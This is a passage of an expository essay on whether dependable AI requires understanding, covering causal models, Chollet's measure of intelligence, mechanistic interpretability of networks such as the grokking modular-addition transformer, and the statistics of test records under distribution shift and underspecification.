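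The reply probably does defeat the argument in many individual cases, including the bus. It doesn't defeat the first premise, because unusual circumstances can combine in more ways than anyone can collect examples of. But the argument from unforeseen cases still depends on the unsupported assumption that a system trained on the separate circumstances can't handle their combination without common sense.

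### Correlations and mechanisms

The argument from causes tries to explain why systems fail when conditions change:

1. A correlation that held under the old conditions may fail under new ones.
2. The mechanisms that produced the correlation mostly persist, since a change in conditions usually alters only a few of them.
3. To predict what happens under the new conditions, a system must know which mechanisms there are and which of them changed, and correlations alone don't contain this information.
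4. A system that is to stay accurate when conditions change must therefore represent mechanisms.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics behind this argument. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels: association (what tends to go with what), intervention (what would happen if we did something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened if things had gone differently). We generally cannot answer a question at one level using only information from a lower one. Suppose a clinic has these invented records of 1,000 people, and that age is the only thing that affects both whether people exercise and whether their hearts fail.

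| Group | People | Heart failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, exercise | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Younger, no exercise | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Older, exercise | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Older, no exercise | 400 | 120 | 30% |

At the level of association, we ask how common heart failure is among people who exercise. It occurs in 45 out of 500, or 9%, compared with 26% among those who don't. Pearl writes this kind of quantity as P(y|x), the probability of y given that we see x.

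At the level of intervention, we ask how common heart failure would be if everybody exercised. It would not be 9%, because the people who exercise now are mostly young. Pearl writes this quantity as P(y|do(x)), and with age as z, his formula for it is:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x, z) P(z), summed over the age groups z

Half of the people are younger and half are older, so if everyone exercised, the rate would be ½ × 5% + ½ × 25% = 15%. If nobody exercised, it would be 20%. Exercise therefore lowers the rate by 5 percentage points, although the raw comparison gives a difference of 17 points.

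At the level of counterfactuals, we ask about one person, such as whether an older woman who never exercised and has had heart failure would have escaped it if she had exercised. Even a perfect randomised trial would only confirm that 25% of people her age have heart failure if they exercise and 30% if they do not. If exercise never harms anyone's heart, then 25 of every 30 people who would have heart failure without exercise would also have it with exercise, so her chance of escaping it was one in six. But the same rates would result if, in every 100 people, exercise saved all 30 who would otherwise have had heart failure and caused it in 25 others, and then she would certainly have escaped it. Choosing between these possibilities requires knowledge of how exercise acts on the heart.

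Suppose, in the same example, that a health campaign persuades everybody to exercise. A system that predicts heart failure from exercise alone will forecast 9%, but the true figure will be 15%, even though nothing about hearts has changed. Pearl concludes that robustness "requires a causal model of the environment" and that nobody can achieve it at the level of association.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use the same reasoning to reach a milder conclusion. They describe a statistical model as a superficial description that holds only while conditions stay fixed. A causal model has a separate module for each mechanism, so a system in a new environment would need to relearn only the few modules that changed. They say causal knowledge "can contribute" to solving the problem of robustness. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022)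 likewise calls the causal view relevant to generalisation beyond the training distribution, but does not call it necessary.

Understanding here means having a causal model, which is close to the main sense of the word in this dispute. If the argument is right, systems built on causes should lose less accuracy when conditions change and adapt from fewer examples. Researchers have since tested these predictions on real data. Systems that learned only correlations and still stayed accurate through many kinds of change would be evidence against the argument.

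The clinic's records suggest how that could happen. A system that used all four rows of the table, and not just exercise, would forecast 15% after the campaign, because the rate within each group stays the same. It would need no concept of a cause. Pearl could fairly ask how anyone knew to include age. The developers might have known some medicine, in which case the causal understanding was theirs, or they might have tried many combinations of inputs and kept the one that stayed most accurate across several clinics. Causal knowledge is also hard for a machine to get. Pearl points out that when one factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, as age does here, the data cannot confirm that it is the only such factor.

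Another reply is based on animals, which Dennett gives as examples of competence without comprehension. Pearl grants that natural selection, which he compares to machine learning, gave eagles and snakes superb vision over millions of years. He thinks such a process is too slow, and contrasts it with the thousand years or so in which humans invented eyeglasses and telescopes by imagining what would happen if they changed things. This is a good argument about speed and invention, but the eagle's eyesight is still an example of dependable behaviour without explicit causal reasoning, since it copes with changing light and unfamiliar ground.

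Schölkopf and colleagues also cite animals in support of their view. They note that animals learn by intervening in the world and from changes in conditions, while machine learning researchers usually treat such changes as a nuisance. A crow that drops a stone to see what happens gets information about causes that no collection of photographs would give it, even if it never reasons about causes in Pearl's sense. Animals are therefore a good counterexample to the claim that a dependable system must be able to answer all of Pearl's questions, but they do little to undermine the weaker claim that it needs more than passively collected correlations.

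### Skill that money can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, approached the problem through the measurement of intelligence. The argument of Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, can be set out as follows:

1. Developers can raise a system's skill at any known task as far as they like, by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data.
2. Skill gained in this way need not extend beyond the cases the developers prepared for.
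3. High skill at a known task is therefore no evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar tasks.
4. What would be evidence is how little built-in knowledge and experience it needs to become skilled at an unfamiliar task.
5. The open world keeps setting unfamiliar tasks, so a system that works there needs this efficiency.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) explain that if two agents reach the same level at a new task, the one that needed less experience, knowledge or built-in advantage is more intelligent. It also matters how much the task differs from those the system has already met, since learning a near-copy of an old task is little evidence of intelligence.

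Chollet uses an imaginary lookup table to show that a system can be skilled without being intelligent. The table stores past situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game, but it would never get better at anything it had not stored. People aren't born knowing chess, so a human champion must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for other things. Chollet thinks we wrongly make the same inference about skilled machines.

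Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A system generalises locally if it handles new cases of a known task, such as new photographs of cats and dogs. It generalises broadly if it handles situations its makers could not foresee across a whole field, such as driving or housework. It generalises extremely if it can take on entirely new kinds of task, as people do. In 2019 he judged that deep learning had reached only the local level. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of simulated play and beat top human players. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. He allowed that methods derived from deep learning might do better one day.

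Chollet's argument requires only that a system be able to form new skills. The system need not have common sense, a model of causes, or the ability to explain its skills. The argument predicts that scores on tasks known in advance will be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones, and Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to test systems on unfamiliar tasks. The argument would be seriously weakened if practising a huge range of known tasks made a system good at learning new ones, because the second premise would then be false for systems trained at that scale. Large language models are the obvious candidates, since they can often learn a task from a few examples in the user's request. A supporter of Chollet would still call them inefficient because of their vast training, but a user who needs the new task done will care little about how much text the model was trained on.

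*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it defines intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that tests like ARC measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

The more serious objection, where reliability is concerned, is that a system can learn quickly without performing dependably. Suppose a trainee radiologist adapts to a new scanner after ten images and then misreads 5% of them, while a machine needs 100,000 images and then misreads 1%. The trainee is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure, but once both have learned, the machine is more reliable. Chollet accepts the underlying principle, calling task-specific performance "a perfectly appropriate and effective measure" when the only goal is to do the task as first specified.

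Efficient learning matters to reliability when conditions change faster than developers can collect data. At 100 X-rays a day, the trainee would be ready within a morning, but the machine would need nearly three years, and patients need diagnoses in the meantime. How much this matters depends on how often conditions change, which differs greatly between a hospital and a busy road. Chollet cites a finding that even 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive by example alone.

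### After the rise in benchmark scores

Marcus has held his position through several generations of language models. In Fortune (2025) he noted that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI built with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, still occasionally made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. That June, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he found that language models were still "easily led astray" in chess, even though its rules have long been stable and a model of the game should be comparatively easy to learn. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, Marcus wrote that the problems he had been pointing out for 25 years "still lingered".

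Marcus argues in The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I* that even very large models don't fully understand the concepts they meet, and that this is why they sometimes get answers wrong. The errors are evidence that the models are unreliable, but weaker evidence that a lack of understanding is the cause. A radiologist who understands lungs also makes mistakes, and newer models have since replaced the ones Marcus was writing about. The errors would support his explanation if a model followed the rules in common positions but broke them in rare ones.

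By early 2026 some researchers were claiming that machines had already reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term originally meant flexible competence that transfers to novel situations, not success on a fixed set of tests. Capraro added, in a summary reproduced in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), that completely different processes can produce the same behaviour. Classifiers A and B, which have identical scores, are an example. But this is only a reason not to infer understanding from a score, and a critic who infers that understanding is absent also needs separate evidence.

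Marcus's diagnosis has become less unusual. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman tackles AI's missing link*, reports that many of the researchers who built modern AI are now working on world models, which he says today's systems lack. Their interest shows where they expect progress, but it doesn't establish that the lack of a world model causes current errors.

Mitchell has moved towards questions of evidence. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, she recommends the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. She points to Oscar Pfungst's study of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, as an example to follow. In 1907 Pfungst showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse had been reading people's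 faces. Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran a similar test on GPT-3 and later GPT models. They took letter puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and rearranged the alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Such experiments reveal a weakness without requiring a definition of understanding.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) observes that people who are good at one kind of problem are often good at similar ones, but that this doesn't hold for current AI. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is notable support for the view that something is missing, because he helped to build them. However, he was judging how well the models generalise, not how well they do on tasks they have been tested on.

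## The case that understanding is a matter of internal structure and degree

Sutskever's comparison treats generalisation as a matter of degree. Some philosophers and AI researchers treat understanding the same way and don't give a yes-or-no answer on whether a machine has it. On their view, a system understands a subject to the extent that its internal organisation lets success on familiar cases carry over to new ones. This organisation can cover a wide or narrow range of cases, and a system can have it for one task but not another. To find it, researchers have to examine how the system produces its answers.

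### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers first list every possible conversation of that length in which one party's contributions all make sense. When a person types sentence A, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the person replies with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

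The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He does not require that process to resemble a human one, and allows that Martians who behaved like us but processed information differently could still be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The behaviour does eventually reveal this, since the machine has nothing to type once its list runs out, but a judge who tested it only in hour-long conversations would see no sign of that limit.

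Block considers the objection that such a machine would have to be impossibly large. He arbitrarily supposes that 10^15 of an estimated 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations. Block describes a more economical version with a single prepared reply to each thing the person might type, so that only the person's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities. That still leaves 10^750 conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 particles, so even with one entry per particle, the programmers would run out of particles at the person's sixth sentence.

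Block replies that his argument needs only that the machine be logically possible. He adds that a reduced version might even be physically possible, if the conversation kept to a basic vocabulary of 850 words and the machine had to do only as well as most people. But he grants that these limits only postpone the explosion in numbers. The numbers matter for real systems without such limits, so a system that copes with most open-ended inputs must be working out replies it never stored. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem, because Classifier B, which diagnoses pneumonia from the mark in the corner, isn't a lookup table either. Its rule applies to every possible X-ray, including those it gets wrong.

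### Concepts, facts and principles

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, which offers a way to find out what a system does instead of looking answers up. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings from this field to distinguish three tiers of understanding. They start by assuming that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected.

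At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude what physical form it had, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore influences what the model writes rather than just accompanying mentions of the bridge.

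The middle tier is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and may keep track of facts that change. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its developers removed every game with one particular opening from the training data, a quarter of all possible games, and the network still produced legal moves after that opening. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the network's internal activity. When they altered its record of a disc, it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. It takes further tests to determine whether such a record is coherent enough to count as a world model. Towards the end of a game, the network seemed to rely less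 on this record, perhaps because simpler rules were enough.

A model reaches the top tier, principled understanding, when it replaces a store of separate facts with a procedure that generates them. The clearest example is in arithmetic.

### A network that learned to add on a circle

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a random 30% of these sums and held back the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or neighbours.

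The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the held-out sums shot up to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". By examining the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it had learned. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate it with 55 + 71, which is 126, or 13 after one full turn of the clock:

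1. The network turns each number into an angle. On the simplest circle, one step is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 becomes 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the two angles with the formulas cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The total, 401.4 degrees, is the same position as 41.4 degrees, so the network needs no separate step to subtract 113.
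3. For each possible answer from 0 to 112, it turns back by that answer's angle and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. The cosine has its highest value, 1, when nothing remains, and this happens only for 13.
4. It does the same on several circles at once and adds up the scores.

The last step is necessary because one circle gives too narrow a margin. On the simplest circle, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five other circles, on which one step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times the basic angle. Each of these circles also has wrong answers that score 0.998, but those answers differ from circle to circle. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer, 13, scores 5 in total and 14 scores about −2.

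To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Performance dropped sharply when they removed any of the five circles and improved slightly when they removed everything else. They also tracked how the method developed during training:

| Passes through the training sums | Inside the network | Performance on held-out sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Poor |
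| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circle method forms alongside the memorised answers | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Rises to nearly 100% |

The change came from weight decay, a part of the training procedure that penalises large weights. The circle method gets the sums right with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so the penalty favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure towards simplicity, the networks never changed in this way.

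The network began much like Block's machine, with a stock of about 3,830 answers, and ended with one procedure for all 12,769. That is a real gain in understanding on Beckmann and Queloz's view, but a narrow one. The held-out sums were selected at random from the same table, so they were in-distribution. The network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could switch to a 12-hour clock without more training. Reliable addition on this clock doesn't require the circle method either, since an ordinary computer could easily store all 12,769 answers, but the method is valuable here because the network was trained on fewer than a third of them.

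Later research has found similar methods elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same delayed jump and use of trigonometry in a network that generates images of the answers. Multiplication seemed to need a much messier method until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed it with more suitable mathematics and found that the network converts multiplication into addition. Researchers who find no compact method inside a network may therefore have looked for it in the wrong way. Two networks with the same score may also use different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same sums, but argues that these share a more abstract algorithm.

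### Many mechanisms in one model

A large language model is much less tidy, and Beckmann and Queloz call it a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at around 92 while another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. Other mechanisms only reproduce memorised text. When Merullo and colleagues, whose 2025 work Beckmann and Queloz cite, removed the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs, the model became much worse at reproducing such text but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

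A question such as "does this model understand arithmetic?" may have no single answer. A model with a good mechanism may also still behave badly. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but the models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, because mechanisms that respond to the content outweigh the one that follows the logic. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the understanding a model has is a weaker basis for trust than a human expert's.

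They also distinguish crystallised understanding, which training has fixed, from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle for a new kind of problem. The addition network has only the crystallised kind. Chollet's argument was about the fluid kind, so he could accept everything Nanda and colleagues found and still deny that the network is intelligent.

### Different modes of understanding

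In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers who work on language processing, 51% said that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% said it could not. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) cite this split in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* and suggest that the question may be too crude, because machines may understand in ways that differ from ours.

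Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as a drive towards compact models based on causes, and give the history of astronomy as an example. Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Ptolemy's circles were useful for the planets they had been fitted to, but Newton's theory also works for comets and spacecraft. Language models, by contrast, draw on vast numbers of statistical patterns. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call those patterns shortcuts if they let a machine do everything that human concepts let us do. They expect machines to do better where a problem requires a lot of recorded knowledge, and people to do better where there is little data and the causes are strong.

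This advice would help people decide which tasks to give a machine, but it is too general to show whether a particular system will cope with a particular change. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer neither define understanding nor explain how to evaluate it. Krakauer himself is reluctant to credit current models with understanding. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Could AI ever truly understand*, he compares them to an abacus and warns that "we cannot confuse having this tool with having an understanding". In *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, however, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) propose that language models build their own form of understanding from text.

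### Whether the view is true by definition

Molière made fun of doctors who said opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. If we define understanding as whatever lets a system succeed on new cases, then saying that a system generalises because it understands looks just as empty.

The addition network provides a good reply. Nanda and colleagues identified the circle method from the network's weights and activity, without using its held-out score. The method was largely in place well before the score rose, and removing it ruined performance. The claim that this structure causes the generalisation could have turned out to be false, so it is not true by definition. But the reply relies on hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues knew which five circles to track only after studying the finished network, and they say they could not have predicted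 when the score would jump.

Beckmann and Queloz also avoid the circle, since they define understanding by connections and not by success. But simple, unified connections are not enough for understanding that survives a change of scanner. Classifier B connects thousands of images through one simple rule, yet that rule carries over to new patients only as long as the old scanner stays in use. The connections must also hold after the change, and examining the classifier alone won't reveal which ones will.

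Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, think we attribute understanding to other people because it lets us predict their behaviour without knowing in detail how their minds work. By that standard, the word "understanding" is worth using for a machine if it helps people predict what the machine will do in cases they haven't tried, even if, as a critic might say, the word adds nothing to a description of the mechanism.

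Block faced a related complaint, that he had given "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a condition about inner workings. He answered with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and holds his own by playing each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops thinking of Jones as a genius, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already takes account of how people produce their performances.

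### Meaning and consciousness

Another objection is that internal organisation leaves out what words are about. Mitchell and Krakauer report the example of the word "tickle", which people understand because they have bodies, while a language model has only the word's relations to other words. *Language writ large* calls the missing element sensorimotor grounding, the ability to connect words to things in the world through the senses and movement.

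The addition network gives this view some support. It received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it would have learned the same method if those symbols had stood for 113 seats around a table. Nothing inside the network makes the symbols represent numbers rather than seats.

Grounding, the connection between words and things, matters for reliability when a task depends on it. If a system writes accurately about pneumonia but can't recognise it in an X-ray, a test with images will reveal the failure. Some researchers who accept that understanding comes in degrees still insist on grounding. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as graded and open to behavioural tests, but argues that models trained only on text lack it, and that current ways of adding images or other senses give only a shallow form.

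Beckmann and Queloz's tiers also leave out consciousness, and the evidence for them doesn't show that a model experiences anything. Anyone who uses "understanding" to mean conscious comprehension, as Searle did in the Chinese room, can therefore accept all the findings, including how accurately the addition network adds, and still deny that it understands anything.

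## How far a record of successes reaches

Testers can count a system's successes and failures without deciding whether it understands anything. Statisticians can then work out how strongly the count supports the system's reliability, as long as later cases come from the same population as the tests. This evidence is good enough for many everyday purposes, but it is weak for rare disasters and does not cover kinds of case that the tests left out.

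### Runs without a failure

Suppose a system passes n tests in a row, and the tests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chance of failing another. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean run unlikely. To find the rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time, we solve:

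(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. One failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, at least 95% of such test runs would have included a failure. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

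Tests can easily fail to be independent. If the 3,000 tests are X-rays of only 300 patients, ten images each, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests, and the bound is then closer to 1%. Lowering the bound tenfold also takes ten times as many tests. A hospital that wants an error rate below 1% can run enough tests to show it, but people who build cars and aircraft need much lower rates.

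### Disasters too rare to count

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence, which is the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

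Real fleets will eventually have fatal crashes, and measuring a rate takes longer than bounding it. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injury rates are more practical to test. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock also point out that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars get safer.

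Software engineers had faced this problem decades earlier. Civil aviation commonly required critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Such a strict limit is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure from any one system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

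They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should conclude after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it runs for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of running another t hours without failure is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds on the next thousand. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine. If an engineer tests a program for 1,000 hours and expects it to run for a million without failing, nearly all her confidence must come from something other than the test.

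Debugging doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, the total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio was 70. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

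Other evidence gives limited assurance. Suppose a company's method has produced ten successful systems out of ten. An observer who started with no opinion about the method would put the chance that the next system succeeds at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. Mathematical proofs about a program apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all these sources of evidence combined fell well short of demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours.

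In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their earlier message still valid but denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made it feasible to run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Confidence then depends on whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program marks the answers correctly, and running more simulations doesn't establish either.

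A human driving test lasts well under an hour, so by the rule of three, passing it is almost no evidence about the risk of a fatal crash. Examiners pass learners anyway, partly because a learner resembles millions of earlier ones whose crash records are known, and partly because she presumably knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. A reliabilist will stress the first reason, and someone who thinks dependability needs understanding will stress the second. People can't assume that either reason applies to a new kind of machine.

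### Cases the tests left out

All these calculations assume that the population stays the same. Suppose a classifier has a 1% error rate on familiar cases, and testers have checked so many that they know this figure almost exactly. Later, 10% of its cases are of a kind that no test included. If e is the error rate on the new kind, the total is:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × e = 0.9% + 0.1e

The record doesn't restrict e, the error rate on the new kind of case, so e could be anything from 0% to 100% and the total error rate anything from 0.9% to 10.9%. Another ten million familiar cases would not narrow this range, but a few hundred cases of the new kind would. By the rule of three, 300 cases of the new kind without a failure would put e below 1% and the total below 1.0%.

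New kinds of case don't always arrive as a separate group that somebody can sample. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived limits on the error of a classifier when the whole population changes. One of their results, in slightly simplified form, is:

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + d + E|f_old(X) − f_new(X)|

Here d measures how far the two populations of inputs differ. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of inputs, between the share of old cases and the share of new cases that fall in the set. f_old and f_new are the rules that give the right answer in each population, and for yes-or-no questions the last term is the share of inputs on which those rules disagree. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, states a related version for a newly trained model, with an added term that shrinks as the training set grows.

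The record supplies the error on old cases. Developers can learn about d by comparing old and new images, even if nobody has diagnosed the new ones, and Ben-David and colleagues define a narrower measure of distance that can be estimated this way. But developers can't learn the last term from undiagnosed images, however many they have. If a revised definition of pneumonia changes the right answer for 5% of images, the images still look the same, so somebody has to relabel some of them to detect the change.

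The two hospitals show how loose the bound can be. When North replaces its scanner, the share of images with a mark in the corner falls from 50% to zero, so d is 50%. If the right diagnosis for each image stays the same, the bound is 1% + 50% + 0, or 51%. Classifier B then calls everyone healthy and gets 50% of the pooled cases wrong, which is close to the bound. Classifier A has the same bound even though its error stays at 1%, because the theorem gives only the worst result compatible with a score and a shift.

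A system can also change the population it makes predictions about. Grote and colleagues give the example of epidemic models that governments use to decide when to end lockdowns. The decision affects how the disease spreads, so the forecast alters the events it predicts.

### Equal scores, unequal behaviour

A and B, which come from two different teams, learned different things. The same can happen when one team trains the same kind of model twice on the same data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently in use.

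They distinguish this from shortcuts that any model must use to score well on the data. One skin cancer classifier relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. The ink may have carried information from the surgeon's examination that was missing from the rest of the picture, in which case a model needed it to get the best possible score. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, some of the top-scoring models are free of the defect, but developers can't tell from the test which ones.

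In a standard epidemic model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days on average, so early infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. Take two invented diseases, one with β = 0.3 and D = 10, the other with β = 1.2 and D = 1. Both grow at a rate of 0.2, so early case counts can't distinguish them. But if nobody intervenes, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and about 1.5% at the peak of the second. A forecaster who fits the early data perfectly could end up with either prediction, depending on the fitting program's starting value.

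D'Amour and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training groups of models that differed only in arbitrary details, chiefly the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. They then compared how much performance varied within each group on the ordinary test and on harder material.

| Models | Ordinary test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers (ResNet-50) | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
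| 30 larger image classifiers (BiT) | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Low-contrast images: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 language models judging whether sentences are similar | Correlation with human judgements: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of the model's gender associations with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 language models working out what a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | The same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

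The language models were versions of BERT, which Google released in 2018. D'Amour and colleagues trained it from scratch five times, then adapted each copy to each task 20 times. In the sentence task, some adapted models rated "a woman" and "a mechanic" much less alike than others did, although their test scores were nearly the same.

Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal scans differed only in the random start of their final training stage, yet their performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly trustworthy probabilities on all four familiar cameras, but on the fifth, one model's probabilities were clearly more trustworthy than the other's.

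Among the 50 image classifiers, a slightly higher score on the ordinary test did not predict a higher score on corrupted images. But underspecification explains less of the failure than the paper's title might suggest, because most of the loss was common to all the models. Accuracy fell from about 76% on the ordinary test to around 20% on pixelated images in all 50, and changing the seed shifted the result by only a few points.

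Miller, Taori and colleagues later qualified the result in another way. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), they compared many different image models and found that, on several natural shifts, models with better ordinary scores also did better on the shifted data, in a strikingly regular pattern. The pattern was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals. This finding is compatible with the earlier one. A model that scores 90% will usually perform better on new photographs than one that scores 70%, but this doesn't help someone choose between models that all score 76%. A regular pattern on photographs is also only a weak reason to expect one on tissue slides.

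### Claims that a record can support

Operators can often shrink the untested share of cases. A hospital can permit a classifier only on the scanners it was tested on and only for the kinds of patients the test represented. In the mixture example, cutting the new kind from 10% of cases to 1% reduces the worst possible overall error rate from 10.9% to just under 2%. This restriction makes the classifier less useful, and somebody still has to recognise a new case when it arrives.

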